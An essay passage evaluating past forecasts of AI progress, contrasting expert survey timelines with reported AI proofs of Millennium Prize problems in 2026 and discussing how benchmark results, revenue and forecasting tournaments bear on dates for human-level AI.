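The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a long-standing open problem until about 2054. The survey's examples included the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which a foundation offered $1 million each in 2000. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its agents, to the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In November, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as Mowshowitz records in *AI #196* (2026).

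The researchers' median forecast was 29 years, but the breakthrough came in less than two. A forecaster with that median and a σ of 1 would have given about a 1 in 400 chance of arrival by September 2026. With a σ of 1.5, the chance would have been 1 in 33. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had assumed that having new ideas would be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who predicted the breakthrough. When he did so in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

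In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis to explain why human-level AI is hard to date. They distinguished "grind", steady work that project managers can schedule, from insight, which nobody can schedule. They took the conjecture's age as weak evidence that a proof wasn't close, but thought any forecast would need very wide error bars. Their advice about error bars has held up better than their inference from the conjecture's age. AI turned a problem that seemed to need a rare insight into one that developers could attack with computing power, which a forecaster who looked only at the history of mathematics could not have foreseen.

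### From benchmarks to a date for human-level AI

The date for human-level AI can't be corrected simply by subtracting the error in the mathematics forecast. The same researchers gave a 50% date of 2042 for HLMI, and AI solved a Millennium problem 28 years earlier than they expected. The same shift would put HLMI in 2014, which has already passed.

The calculation fails because abilities don't arrive in the order people expect. Researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every human task twelve years before a machine could solve such a mathematical problem. This wasn't contradictory, since no human had solved the problem either. But a machine solved it first, even though that sounded harder, and robots still can't do every manual job. Part of the surprise was specific to mathematics, where a computer can check every step of an answer.

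AI researchers have overestimated how long AI would take to learn simpler tasks. 80,000 Hours notes that in 2022 they expected AI to be unable to write simple Python code until about 2027. In 2023 they moved the date to 2025, though AI could arguably do it already. These consistent errors are a reason to move their HLMI date earlier, but they aren't enough to determine by how much.

Accuracy over a year or two doesn't show whose long-range date to believe. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast faster gains on benchmarks than people who expected it later. The two groups scored about equally well, and the slight advantage of those with later dates could easily be chance. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the settled questions was unrelated to people's views of the risks to humanity by 2100. Individual forecasters in that tournament, including superforecasters, also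 failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

Forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Erdil as an example, since much of their disagreement is about how closely benchmark progress tracks progress towards AGI. By the end of 2025, AI was scoring above human experts on RE-Bench, but companies still needed their researchers. RE-Bench problems give quick feedback and can mostly be worked on one at a time, whereas real research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. Naam found slower growth in the length of real tasks inside OpenAI, which suggests that the gap between benchmark performance and real research hasn't closed.

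By the end of 2025, AI companies' annualized revenue was almost twice what a group of unusually bullish forecasters had expected. This counts against Patel's earlier remark that models become more impressive as fast as people who forecast early dates predict, but more useful only as fast as people who forecast late dates predict.

Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or GDP. In 2025 he wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. But this is weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive, because people who expected it in 2028 and people who expected it in 2050 mostly made the same prediction for 2026. It is evidence only against forecasts of mass unemployment by now.

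The tournament's next questions fall due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book about superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, too little to show who had the better view of AI.
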